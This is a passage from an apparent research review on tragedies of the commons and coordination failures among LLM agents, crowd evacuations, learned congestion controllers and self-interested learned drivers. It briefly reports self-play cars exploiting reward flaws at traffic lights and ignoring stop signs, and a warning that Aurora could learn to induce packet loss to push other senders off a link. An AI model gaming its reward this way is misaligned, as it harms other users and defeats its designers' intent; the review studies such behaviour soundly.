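Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether self-interest alone would have drained the reserve by calculating what four agents would do if each minimised its own cutbacks and grid purchases over time. They repeated the calculation for several discount factors, and the table gives the resulting reserve gaps.

| Discount factor | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 or 0.95 |
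|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 10% above peak regrowth | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Demand 20% above | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Demand 20% above, with faster regrowth | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

From 0.94 upwards, self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve without needing threats. Because no agent may draw more than it needs that night, the others cannot simply take what one agent saves, and the agent that saved gets part of the benefit later.

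At a discount factor of 0.90, the agents face a tragedy of the commons. Each agent does best by overdrawing, but a planner with the same discount factor, acting for all four, would have kept the reserve at or above half in both main scarcity conditions. The same reserve can therefore produce a tragedy when agents are impatient but not when they are patient.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a coordination failure, meaning that independent choices led to an avoidable bad outcome. Game theorists usually define the term more narrowly, requiring the agents to be stuck in a poor equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.95 there is a good equilibrium, but the paper does not establish that draining the reserve is an equilibrium too. The agents also could not have reacted to a rival overdrawing, because they never saw one another's draws.

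Short-sightedness fits the gaps better. In the two main scarcity conditions, GPT's gaps match those of self-interested agents with a discount factor of 0.91 to 0.92. Gemini's gaps correspond to a slightly lower factor, 0.90 to 0.91, and Grok's to one of about 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues present this match as a description of what happened to the reserve, not as a measurement of how the models weigh the future.

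That caution is justified, because no single discount factor fits all the results. With faster regrowth, agents with a discount factor of 0.90 would have produced a gap of 0.193, but the models' gaps were more than three times as large. Discounting could explain those gaps only if the models were much less patient in that condition than in the others.

The agents may instead have misjudged how the reserve refills. Their instructions included the phrase "more inflow when the reserve has room", which is true above half capacity and false below it. With demand 20% above peak regrowth, a reserve of 30 kWh gains about 9.2 kWh a day and a reserve of 10 kWh gains only about 5.1. Agents saw the expected inflow for only the current round, so they could not see it shrinking. An agent that trusted the description would have underestimated the harm of drawing the reserve down. Gemini's improvement with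 more reasoning also fits this explanation.

Uncertainty about the length of the run could have had the same effect as impatience. A discount factor of 0.90 is like expecting ten rounds in total, and 0.95 is like expecting twenty. Draining the reserve may have been sensible for an agent that expected ten rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations cover an unlimited number of rounds, while the runs stopped after 24.

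The calculations are also approximate. They assume that each agent always draws, contributes and cuts back by the same fractions, and they count a set of choices as an equilibrium if the search finds no way for an agent to improve its result by more than about 5%. They could therefore miss a small incentive to overdraw, even at 0.95. Giving a single agent its own reserve, as Perolat and colleagues did with their orchard, would help settle the question, because if the agent drained that reserve too, conflict with other agents could not be the cause.

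### Restraint among rivals that do not hold back

The agents in OpenHarvest, the second game in *OpenSocialJax*, had a much better description of regrowth. According to their instructions, a tree cell whose apple has been eaten grows a new one only while other apples hang nearby, and a patch eaten bare produces nothing more in that trial. Five agents shared six patches for up to 400 steps. They replayed the same orchard five times, carrying their own notes from one trial to the next. They had to discover how many points each colour and ripeness of apple was worth.

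All eight models used up the orchard in every trial. Agents knew when a trial would end and leftover apples were worth nothing, so stripping the orchard in the final steps would have been harmless. But teams of every model except Claude Opus 5.5 stripped it early, and did not improve with experience. Claude's agents earned 13.5 points each per trial, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six. The scores imply that each Claude agent ate about 16 apples per trial and each of the others about 14, so Claude's restraint only modestly increased its harvest. Most of its lead came from picking apples when they were worth the most.

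Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial and then ran out sooner. From the third trial on, nearly all its agents had concluded that waiting for apples to regrow was not worthwhile. One, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". In a mixed team with four other models, Claude's agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for teams of the other models.

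These notes read like the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt, who would hold back if the others did. To test the game's structure, *OpenSocialJax* told some of five copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the whole group and the rest to care only about their own score. The selfish agents earned more however many cooperators there were, which makes the game a tragedy of the commons. However, the test used one model and only three orchards for each mix of roles, and Claude's agents might have practised a more profitable form of restraint.

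### From four agents to hundreds

The temptation to overharvest also depends on how many agents share the stock. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer programs, instead of calling a model for every move. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that put the group first, and half asked for a selfish one.

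In their common-pool game, a slow agent takes half of its equal share of the stock and a fast agent takes all of it. Whatever remains regrows by the formula above, with r equal to 2. If everyone is slow, they take half the stock and it grows back completely, but if everyone is fast, the stock is gone after one round. If agents never change their speed, the formula implies that the stock can last indefinitely only if fewer than a third of them are fast.

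We can also use the formula to calculate how much a single fast agent gains over the game's 20 rounds if all the others stay slow. In a group of four, the agent noticeably reduces the stock it depends on, so it earns only about 15% more than it would by going slowly. In a group of 64, its effect on the stock is tiny and it earns nearly twice as much.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. After every set of games, each user compared results with another user picked at random and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The table gives the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

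| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with group-minded strategies | 56% | 19% |
| Welfare | 91% | 15% |

So copying successful users led to a good outcome in small groups and a poor one in large groups. Willis and colleagues suggest that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of restrained agents, whose high earnings lead others to copy them. The outcome also depended on the model. In groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, whose strategies kept the stock in good condition even when all of them were selfish. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare even when all of them were group-minded. Group-minded strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every group size, so large groups could have sustained the stock, but users abandoned those strategies because the selfish ones earned more.

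The simulation leaves out much that could help real users. Its agents were anonymous, could not communicate, had only two speeds, and kept the same program for the whole game. Changing how strongly users responded to differences in earnings altered the figures, but larger groups still did worse.

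## Pushing harder through a doorway or a data link

Agents that send too fast on the shared channel crowd one another, but the channel's capacity stays the same. At a doorway, pushing harder can reduce the number of people who get through each minute. In *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (2000), Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek predicted this effect, known as faster-is-slower, from a computer model of crowds.

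### How a crowd blocks its own exit

Each simulated person in the model has a desired speed and pushes harder the further their actual speed falls below it. An 80 kg person stuck in a jam pushes with a force of 160 newtons if they want to walk at 1 metre a second, and 800 newtons if they want to run at 5 metres a second. At a crowded door, desired speed therefore measures how hard people push more than how fast they move.

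People in the model keep their distance from one another when they can. Once their bodies touch, friction makes it hard for them to slide past each other, and this friction increases as they press together more tightly.

Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room through a door 1 metre wide. Up to a desired speed of about 1.5 metres a second, hurrying shortened the evacuation. Above that speed, friction locked people into arches across the doorway, much as grains jam in a funnel. Each arch stopped the flow until it broke and released a burst of people, and these stoppages added more time than the hurrying saved. Above about 5 metres a second, the pressure began to injure people, who then blocked the way for others.

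Impatience can make this worse. If people want to move faster the longer they have been held up, a delay makes them push harder, which causes more delay. Helbing and colleagues suggest that people walking against the flow could be enough to start this spiral, even without a fire.

### Experiments with people, sheep and glass beads

The model's creators could find no suitable data on real escapes, so the evidence came later. Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks*, tested the prediction by asking about 95 volunteers to leave a room as quickly as possible through a door 69 centimetres wide. In some runs the volunteers had to avoid all contact, in others they could touch lightly, and in the most competitive runs they could push softly. As the rules allowed more contact, the average gap between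 one person and the next grew longer and long stoppages became much more common. *Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* (Arita, Cividini and Appert-Rolland, 2015) puts the increase in evacuation time in such experiments at typically 15 to 20%.

In the experiment, pushing slowed the evacuation at desired speeds below the model's threshold of 1.5 metres a second. Pastor and colleagues estimated desired speed from how fast the group approached the door, which was 0.41 metres a second when contact was forbidden and 0.72 when pushing was allowed. In the original simulation, which had a wider door, that increase would have made the evacuation quicker.

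The same team filmed sheep rushing through a barn door for food. On cool days, the sheep were livelier and approached the door faster, but they took longer to get through. The researchers also ran glass beads down a vibrating slope and through a narrow opening. On a steeper slope, the beads flowed faster between blockages, but each blockage lasted longer. Pushing harder therefore has two opposite effects, and the total time depends on which is larger.

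This may help explain why other experiments disagree. *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023) describes an experiment in which people told to leave forcefully, but without aggression, got out at a significantly higher rate than people told to be calm and patient. Aircraft evacuation trials have also produced opposite results, depending on the layout.

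The effect seems to need physical contact and clogging. According to Arita and colleagues, nobody had shown it in ordinary pedestrian flows with limited contact. Ants don't show it either, because they keep their spacing even under stress. One experiment found that ants left more slowly when exposed to a lot of repellent, but Pastor and colleagues note that the repellent had damaged their ability to move.

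In simulations, the effect also reverses when people push extremely hard. Sticco, Cornes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond the "faster is slower" effect*, found that evacuation slowed as desired speed rose from about 2 to 8 metres a second, then sped up again. At such pressure, the crowd forces people out of the arches, so long blockages become rarer. No crowd runs at these speeds, but a very large crowd pushing moderately can create similar pressure. Emptying a room this way would be unsafe, since people in the original model were injured at about 5 metres a second.

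### When pushing is a social dilemma

Faster-is-slower is only a physical effect in glass beads, because beads have no interests. Among people, it becomes a social dilemma if pushing gets a person out sooner but delays the group. The experiments cannot show whether pushing has both effects, because they changed the instructions for everyone at once.

Suppose 100 people are leaving through a door at a rate of one a second, and each person who pushes lengthens every gap by 0.2%. Someone 50th in line who pushes past ten others gets out after about 40 seconds instead of 50. The others wait about 20 seconds longer in total, half because ten people have each moved back a place and half because the whole line is slower. If everyone pushes equally hard, nobody gains a place, and the average wait rises from about 50 seconds to about 60. This is a tragedy of the commons, because anyone who then stopped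 pushing would fall behind, so everyone keeps pushing.

If pushing gained no places, the 50th person would lose a tenth of a second by doing it. There would be no dilemma, though people might still push because they didn't know it slowed them down.

In *Game theory in models of pedestrian room evacuation*, Bouzat and Kuperman (2013) built this choice into a simulation in which people move between squares on a grid. When two people try to enter the same square, their chances of getting it depend on whether each is patient or pushy. The table gives the chance for the person on the left.

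| | The other is patient | The other is pushy |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Pushy** | 1/P | 1/(2P) |

P measures how much a pushy person's attention to the conflict hinders their own movement. When P is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When P is above 2, it is a stag hunt, and a person does better by being patient if the chance that the other will be patient is above 1/(P − 1), which is one half when P is 3. The same door can therefore produce a tragedy of the commons or a coordination problem, depending on how much pushing hinders the person who does it.

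Entirely pushy crowds always took longer to leave than entirely patient ones. But in mixed crowds, patient people sometimes left sooner than pushy ones, even when being pushy was the better choice in each encounter. When two patient people meet, they never waste a turn on a conflict, and this can make up for the squares that patient people lose to others. We therefore can't tell from the payoffs of a single step whether the whole evacuation is a dilemma.

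Models with different assumptions produce different games. In *Patient and impatient pedestrians in a spatial game for egress congestion*, Heliövaara, Ehtamo and colleagues derive payoffs that make the choice between patience and impatience a game of chicken. In *Two-type multi-agent game for egress congestion*, Von Schantz, Ehtamo and Pärnänen (2017) simulated two types of people who differed in how much time they believed they had to get out safely. One type tended to overtake the other, but the whole crowd left less efficiently when it contained more of the overtaking type. This resembles a tragedy of the commons, although overtaking others does not prove that a person got out sooner than they would have by behaving like the other type.

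Too much patience can also hurt the group. In *Effects of individual attitudes and motion decisions in room evacuation models*, Dossetti, Bouzat and Kuperman (2016) simulated 1,000 people who stepped forward only if they had enough free space ahead. In the main version, the room emptied fastest when people waited for a gap of about 0.6 of a body width. When they waited for more than 0.75, many evacuations stalled.

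A few patient people can help if others copy them. *Pedestrian evacuations with imitation of cooperative behavior* (Zablotsky, Kuperman and Bouzat, 2024) simulated crowds in which hurried people calmed down whenever they came within a metre of a patient one. Adding a small number of patient people could shorten the evacuation, even though more people had to get out. But the simulation assumed that people would copy patience and did not test whether they had any reason to.

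It is uncertain how often real crowds face this dilemma. Haghani and Ronchi argue that the evidence does not support the common belief that people compete with one another when their lives are in danger. They also object to the word "panic", which the original paper did much to popularise. A deadly crush can occur even when no one has chosen to gain at others' expense.

### A learned policy whose speed was fixed

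Zhang, Chai and Lykotrafitis (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning with a particle dynamics environment applied to emergency evacuation*, reproduced the faster-is-slower effect with a learned policy. They trained one agent, alone in a simulated room 10 metres square, with a form of Q-learning that also replays stored experience. At each time step, the agent chose one of eight directions to push in, and it lost 0.1 points for every step before it reached the exit.

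The researchers then gave copies of the trained policy to 80 agents and had them all leave through a door 1 metre wide. The agents headed more or less straight for the exit, and took about as long to get out as agents that followed a hand-written rule to head straight for it. When the researchers varied the desired speed from 0.2 to 7 metres a second, evacuation was quickest at around 2.

The experimenters, not the agents, set the desired speed, so the study shows the physical effect but not whether learning agents have an incentive to push too hard. The policy also came from an agent that had never been in a crowd. If that agent could have chosen its speed, it would probably have learned to go as fast as possible, since nobody was in its way. Testing the incentive would require training many agents together and letting each one choose how hard to push.

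### A learned controller for sending data

Each computer sending data on a network chooses its own speed, based on the acknowledgements it receives for packets that arrive. It usually has no direct information about how many others share the link. If they all send too fast, packets wait in a queue, and when the queue is full the link discards some of them. A single link still carries as much as it can, but a network can carry less in total, because one link may use capacity on a packet that the next link discards.

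Most computers make this choice with hand-written rules. A widely used one, TCP CUBIC, cuts its sending rate sharply whenever it loses a packet, even if the loss had nothing to do with congestion. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, replaced such rules with a small neural network called Aurora. Several times a second or less often, depending on the link, Aurora can raise or lower its rate by up to about 2.5%. Its reward is

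10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss,

where throughput is the number of packets delivered per second, latency is the delay in seconds, and loss is the fraction of packets that never arrive. Ten more packets a second are worth 100 points, which is as much as Aurora loses from an extra tenth of a second of delay or from losing another 5% of its packets.

As on the shared channel, the reward includes the harm to Aurora's own packets but not the delay and loss Aurora causes for others. This omission made no difference during training because Aurora was the only sender.

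Jay and colleagues warned that this could change if Aurora trained alongside TCP traffic. It might learn to cause occasional packet loss to force TCP to slow down and free up capacity. This could increase Aurora's reward, because losing 1% of its packets subtracts 20 points, while taking over 50 packets a second that a TCP sender gives up in response adds 500. Jay and colleagues did not report that Aurora had done this.

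### Fair-Aurora and the division of a link

In *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report, Mbrice and Liu (2026) retrained Aurora in a simplified simulator and tested how it shares a link. They measured fairness with Jain's index, which is the square of the senders' total throughput, divided by the product of the number of senders and the sum of their squared throughputs. Equal shares score 1. With two senders, a three-to-one split scores 0.8, and the minimum is 0.5, which occurs when one sender gets all the throughput.

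In their main test, one sender had the link to itself for 50 steps before a second one joined. Two unmodified Auroras shared it fairly well, with an average index of 0.901 over 50 runs and a lowest score of 0.672. Mbrice and Liu had expected worse, because they understood earlier work by Liao and colleagues to have found an index below 0.5 in a similar situation. The index can't fall below 0.5 with two senders, so the earlier figure must involve more senders or be a mistake.

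The unfairness was much clearer when Aurora shared the link with CUBIC. Aurora averaged 3.03 megabits a second and CUBIC only 0.32, for an index of 0.621.

Mbrice and Liu tried three ways to make Aurora fairer. The first subtracted a penalty from its reward whenever it took more than its estimated fair share. The second added two inputs, an estimate of how many others were using the link and Aurora's own share of the capacity, without changing the reward. The third increased the penalty for lost packets, to make Aurora back off sooner. The table shows the rates, in megabits a second, when each modified sender competed with an unmodified Aurora.

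| Change to Aurora | Fairness index | Modified sender's rate | Other sender's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-share penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Sees its share of the link | 0.863 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Loss penalty doubled | 0.820 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
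| Loss penalty × 4 | 0.873 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss penalty × 8 | 0.832 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

None of these scores is higher than the 0.901 of two unmodified Auroras. For the best settings, the shortfall is small compared with the variation between runs, so the changes may have done little harm, but this test gives no sign that they helped. The two senders' combined throughput was about the same in every case, so the changes affected only how the senders divided the link.

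The heaviest fair-share penalty produced the most unequal split. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the agent learned to speed up while it was alone, when the penalty did not apply, and then kept its lead. But they trained each version only once, so one unlucky run could also explain the result.

They then paired the best version of each strategy with CUBIC. The last column shows how much throughput CUBIC lost, on average, compared with having the link to itself.

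| Sender paired with CUBIC | Fairness index | Its rate | CUBIC's rate | Combined | CUBIC's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 0.621 | 3.03 | 0.32 | 3.35 | 24% |
| Fair-share penalty | 0.583 | 3.24 | 0.25 | 3.49 | 33% |
| Sees its share | 0.600 | 3.17 | 0.28 | 3.45 | 28% |
| Loss penalty × 4 | 0.722 | 2.35 | 0.45 | 2.80 | 12% |

Unmodified Aurora sent more than nine times as much as CUBIC, but CUBIC lost only about a quarter of what it could have sent alone. Most of the gap therefore came from CUBIC sending slowly even when alone, probably because it slows down so readily on links that lose packets at random. Judging a fast sender by how unequally the link is shared can greatly overstate the harm it does.

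Only the larger loss penalty made Aurora share the link better with CUBIC, but CUBIC used little of the capacity this freed. Aurora's throughput fell by 0.68 megabits a second and CUBIC's rose by only 0.13, so the link carried 16% less in total.

Mbrice and Liu conclude that giving Aurora information about its share of the link can make it fairer without changing its reward. Their evidence is mainly a single simulated run in which senders joined and left. With three or four senders on the link, the version given this information scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for fairness, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for unmodified Aurora. With two senders, it scored slightly lower than unmodified Aurora, at 0.97 compared with 0.99.

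A lead of 0.01 to 0.03 in one run is weak evidence, and there is also reason to doubt the explanation. Mbrice and Liu argue that an agent that can see its share will learn that hoarding a full link brings little extra reward. But Aurora still gets 10 points for every packet per second it takes from another sender, so the same information could also help it take more. Against CUBIC, the version that saw its share took slightly more than unmodified Aurora.

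## Self-interested learned drivers

A car on a busy road is in much the same position as Aurora on a link. It saves time by going faster or pulling out sooner, while much of the delay this causes falls on other drivers. Cars that learn from their own progress can therefore produce a tragedy of the commons. In some experiments they jam a junction, but in others their selfishness does traffic little harm or even helps it.

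### How a bottleneck loses capacity

Traffic flow, the number of cars that pass a point each hour, equals density, the number of cars per kilometre, multiplied by speed. On a nearly empty road, extra cars slow nobody down, so flow rises with density. Past a critical density, each extra car slows the others so much that flow falls. *Self-Regulating Cars*, by Bhardwaj, Asim and colleagues, draws on several models of this relationship, the oldest from 1935. In that model, speed falls linearly as density rises. If X is density as a fraction of its value at a standstill, flow is proportional to X(1 − X), the same formula as the total payoff on the shared channel, and is highest when X is 1/2.

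Traffic jams can form without any obstacle. Papala, Polani and Tiomkin (2024), in *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation*, use a standard simulation in which each car speeds up when it can, brakes to avoid the car ahead and sometimes slows at random. Above a critical density of cars, these rules alone produce jams that affect traffic over long distances.

A bottleneck can also lose capacity suddenly, an effect called capacity drop. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, studied it on a simulated road based on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then into one. No congestion formed when fewer than 2,300 cars an hour arrived, but it almost always formed above 2,500. Once a jam formed, the outflow fell to about 1,550 cars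 an hour, and the jam did not clear unless the inflow stayed low for a long time.

Suppose one impatient driver triggers a jam that cuts this bottleneck's outflow from 2,300 to 1,550 cars per hour while 100 cars are behind. One car now gets out every 2.32 seconds instead of every 1.57. The last of the 100 loses 76 seconds, and together they lose more than an hour. The impatient driver is ahead of the jam and loses nothing, so has no reason to wait even a few seconds to prevent it.

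### Cars that learned to wait

Vinitsky and colleagues trained automated cars to prevent the jam. These cars made up 5% to 40% of the traffic and controlled their own acceleration just before the bottleneck. The other cars followed a simple rule of driving as fast as they safely could. The automated cars learned to hold back before entering the bottleneck, which also held back the cars behind them, as a traffic light would.

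According to the paper's summary, outflow rose by 20% when 5% of cars were automated and by 33% when 40% were. The gains in its detailed results are slightly smaller. With 3,500 cars arriving an hour, the best controllers let out 1,817 and 2,034 an hour, which is 17% and 31% more than 1,550. At 40%, the automated cars did as well as a traffic light at the entrance.

However, at every step these cars all received the same reward, based on how many cars of any kind had just left the bottleneck, so they were not self-interested. The experiment therefore shows how much restraint can achieve, but not whether selfish cars would learn it.

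Even this shared reward could put the cars in conflict, because a car stopped earning once it left the road. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with two cars. If both enter the bottleneck, they cause congestion and earn 1 each. If only one enters, traffic flows well, but the car that goes through earns nothing and the one that waits earns 2. If both wait, neither earns anything. Waiting is never the worse choice, so self-interested cars may both wait forever. The researchers avoided this by sending cars back to the entrance during training, so that they kept earning.

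Other drivers could also undo the benefit of this restraint. The main results came from a road where nobody could change lanes. When the researchers allowed lane changes, human-driven cars moved into whichever lane was flowing, and much of the gain disappeared if few cars were automated.

### Selfish drivers at a junction

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, trained cars with separate interests. Each car controlled its own steering and acceleration. It earned reward for progress towards its destination and received a bonus or penalty at the end of its trip. A trip failed if the car crashed or left the road. Wrecks stayed in place for two seconds, blocking other cars.

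The researchers compared independent learners with cars trained by their own method, CoPO. A CoPO car learns from a mixed reward,

cos(φ) × its own reward + sin(φ) × the average reward of cars within 10 metres.

At φ = 0° the car is selfish, and at 45° it gives both parts equal weight. CoPO adjusts the angles during training to raise the average reward of all the cars. The table gives the percentage of successful trips, including those by cars that learned only from the neighbourhood average.

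| Scene | Cars at the start | Independent learners | CoPO | Neighbourhood average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 30 | 60.5 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4 | 79.7 | 71.6 |
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8 | 73.7 | 65.7 |
| Tollgate | 40 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 57.3 |
| Parking lot | 10 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 6.3 |

At the intersection, independent learners rushed into the centre and blocked it, so nobody could get through. CoPO cars more often queued and gave way. They also scored higher on successes minus failures per unit of time, so their success was not merely a result of driving slowly.

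Poor learning probably explains part of this apparent tragedy of the commons. At the intersection and the roundabout, independent learners did worse when the researchers tested them with fewer cars than they had trained with, which crowding cannot explain. Peng and colleagues also drew φ at random from a narrow range around zero, so that the cars gave their neighbours no weight on average. This raised success at the intersection to 70.2%, about half of CoPO's improvement, but lowered it in the other four scenes. A clearer test would put one selfish car among CoPO cars and check whether it arrived more often than they did.

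Cars that learned from the average reward of every car on the road made no successful trips in any scene. Peng and colleagues explain that a car could not learn how its own actions had affected the average. A shared reward worked for Vinitsky and colleagues, perhaps because their cars could already drive and only had to learn when to wait.

CoPO cars also coped better with unfamiliar drivers in most scenes. When rule-based cars replaced a quarter of the traffic at the tollgate, the success rate fell from 82.9% to 43.6% for independent learners but only from 86.1% to 85.7% for CoPO. The main exception was the parking lot, where CoPO did worse than independent learning once three-quarters of the cars were rule-based.

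### Newer cars trained by self-play

Both experiments are now dated, mainly because researchers can train cars on far more driving. Each training run by Peng and colleagues covered a little over 2,000 hours of driving, summed across all cars. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses roughly 60 years, or more than half a million hours. Its cars learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves.

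Self-play can now produce very reliable drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes work by Cornelisse and Vinitsky in which cars reached their goals more than 99% of the time, with few collisions, across thousands of scenarios from the driverless-car company Waymo. Those scenarios differ from the packed scenes of 2021, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the many failures of independent learners in 2021 were due as much to training as to self-interest.

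The remaining problems come partly from what cars expect of other drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, cars trained by self-play alone could be rather aggressive and thread through narrow gaps. They caused collisions in 2.1% of cases. Cars whose training also included 30 minutes of human driving data waited for others to pass and caused collisions in 0.6% of cases. A car that has met only copies of itself may rely on other drivers to react as it would, which is dangerous when people react differently. This is closer to a clash of driving conventions than to a tragedy of the commons.

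Other problems come from what the reward leaves out. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a detailed map of a real city. The cars exploited flaws in their reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Stopping takes time, so a car that isn't rewarded for it has little reason to stop when the way looks clear. Designers can change the reward, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that small changes to the balance of goals in a reward can produce qualitatively different driving.

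### How much the worst equilibrium cost

Zanardi and colleagues measured the loss from self-interest more directly, by training the same cars separately and together. Two to four cars had to cross an intersection or merge. Each could keep its lane, slow down, or change lanes. Its penalties included travel time, harsh acceleration and closeness to other cars. In separate training, each car learned to reduce only its own penalties. In joint training, a single policy controlled all the cars and learned to reduce the total penalty across all cars.

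The table shows the total cost of the worst equilibrium found, divided by that of the best outcome found. This ratio approximates the price of anarchy.

| Number of cars | Intersection | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

Self-interest therefore raised costs by 16% to 41% in the worst cases found. Training runs also produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars crossed in different orders. With four cars at the intersection, one run of separate training came close to the lowest total cost, while others settled on worse orders. At least in that case, the loss looks more like a coordination failure than a tragedy of the commons, since selfish cars could settle on a good order as well as a bad one.

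The true ratios are probably higher, because only 5 to 10 training runs converged in each setting. More runs could have found a worse equilibrium or a better joint policy, and either would raise the ratio.

Zanardi and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the ratio. They divided each car's costs into a personal part, such as time and acceleration, and a proximity part, which depends on how close other cars are. Let α be the largest number for which every car's personal cost is at least α times its proximity cost, in every equilibrium and every best outcome. If the proximity cost of using a stretch of road grows in proportion to the number of cars there, the limit works out as

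(5 + 3α)/(2 + 3α).

This limit is 2.5 when α is 0, 1.6 when α is 1 and about 1.18 when α is 5. More weight on personal costs tightens the limit because a driver already takes those costs fully into account, and only the proximity cost includes harm to others that the driver ignores. The limit is looser if drivers are more sensitive to crowding. When the proximity cost can grow with the square of the number of cars, the limit is about 9.6 at α = 0 and 3.3 at α = 1.

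The ratio can be close to 1 even when the avoidable delay is large. Suppose each car loses 4 seconds at a junction when it could have lost only 2. If the rest of the trip takes 10 seconds, the ratio is 14/12, or 1.17. If the rest takes 100 seconds, the ratio is only 1.02, although the avoidable delay is still 2 seconds per car.

All the measured ratios were below 1.5, but this doesn't confirm the theory. The proof covers cars that commit to a whole path in advance, while the trained cars reacted to one another as they drove.

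### Selfish lane choice on a ring

The most optimistic result comes from Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*. They simulated a three-lane ring road 1,000 metres long, with automated cars making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. They tested each share at four traffic densities, for 12 settings in total. Each automated car received a reward for its own speed and a penalty for changing lanes.

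Chen and colleagues report that the cars achieved "collective rationality", meaning that self-interested drivers settle into a pattern in which both automated and human-driven cars travel at least as fast as they otherwise would. Compared with the same mix of cars under the simulator's ordinary lane-changing rule, the highest flow was greater by 90, 130 and 98 cars an hour per lane at three automated shares rising from 25% to 75%.

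The gain came from automated cars gathering over time in the middle and left lanes, while more of the human-driven cars moved to the right. This saved space because the researchers assumed that automated cars follow each other more closely. An automated car stayed 1 second behind another automated car and 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven one, while a human-driven car always stayed at least 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead.

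Suppose half the cars are automated. If they mix at random, the average gap is about 1.31 seconds, which would allow 2,740 cars an hour in each lane. If each type follows only its own kind, the average gap falls to 1.25 seconds, which would allow 2,880. This ignores the length of the cars, but the gain of 140 is similar to the 130 that Chen and colleagues found. An automated car that joins others of its kind can follow more closely, and the space this saves benefits everyone, so private and public interests largely agree.

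The study provides limited evidence about speed. The cars chose their lanes, but a standard car-following rule set their speeds, so no car could learn to drive too fast. They also all used one neural network, as if they belonged to the same company. The reward was not purely selfish, because Chen and colleagues included the lane-change penalty partly to reflect how lane changes affect surrounding traffic. According to them, the automated cars' reluctance to change lanes made it easier for others to do so.

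The results also met the standard in all 12 settings only when the researchers allowed average speeds up to 4% below the baseline. Human-driven cars needed an allowance of only 1%, but the automated cars sometimes lost more speed, up to about 1.5 miles an hour. Chen and colleagues attribute this to slight differences that the learned control introduced on the closed ring, and consider it an acceptable trade-off. Roughly matching ordinary lane changing does not show that selfish driving is close to the best possible.

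### When a selfish car meets its own jam

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the roads they used. Chen and colleagues left out fully congested traffic, where their theory predicts that sorting is unlikely to bring a gain. Their ring also had no merge where one car could trigger a capacity drop. Zanardi and colleagues studied at most four cars, so each car suffered a fairly large share of any delay it caused. Peng and colleagues put 20 or more cars into most of their scenes and replaced each one as soon as it finished or crashed, which kept traffic at the junction heavy.

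On a ring road, drivers also return to the jams they cause. Chen and colleagues' ring held about 75 cars at one of the densities they used. Suppose a driver can either wait 5 seconds or push in and cause 10 minutes of total delay. If that delay spreads evenly around the ring, the driver loses 8 seconds by pushing in, so waiting is better. On an open road, the driver would save 5 seconds by pushing in and leave the whole delay to the drivers behind. The ring reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because the driver would still push in if waiting took 9 seconds.

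In another example of self-interested restraint, Papala and colleagues simulated a looped road and replaced some of the ordinary cars with cars that chose their speed to keep as many future options open as possible. Such a car generally prefers more space ahead and avoids getting stuck behind a slow car. These cars calculated their choices instead of learning them. They had no reward for helping traffic, but flow still improved in most cases. Self-interest may therefore do less harm when a car values room to manoeuvre and not just its current speed.

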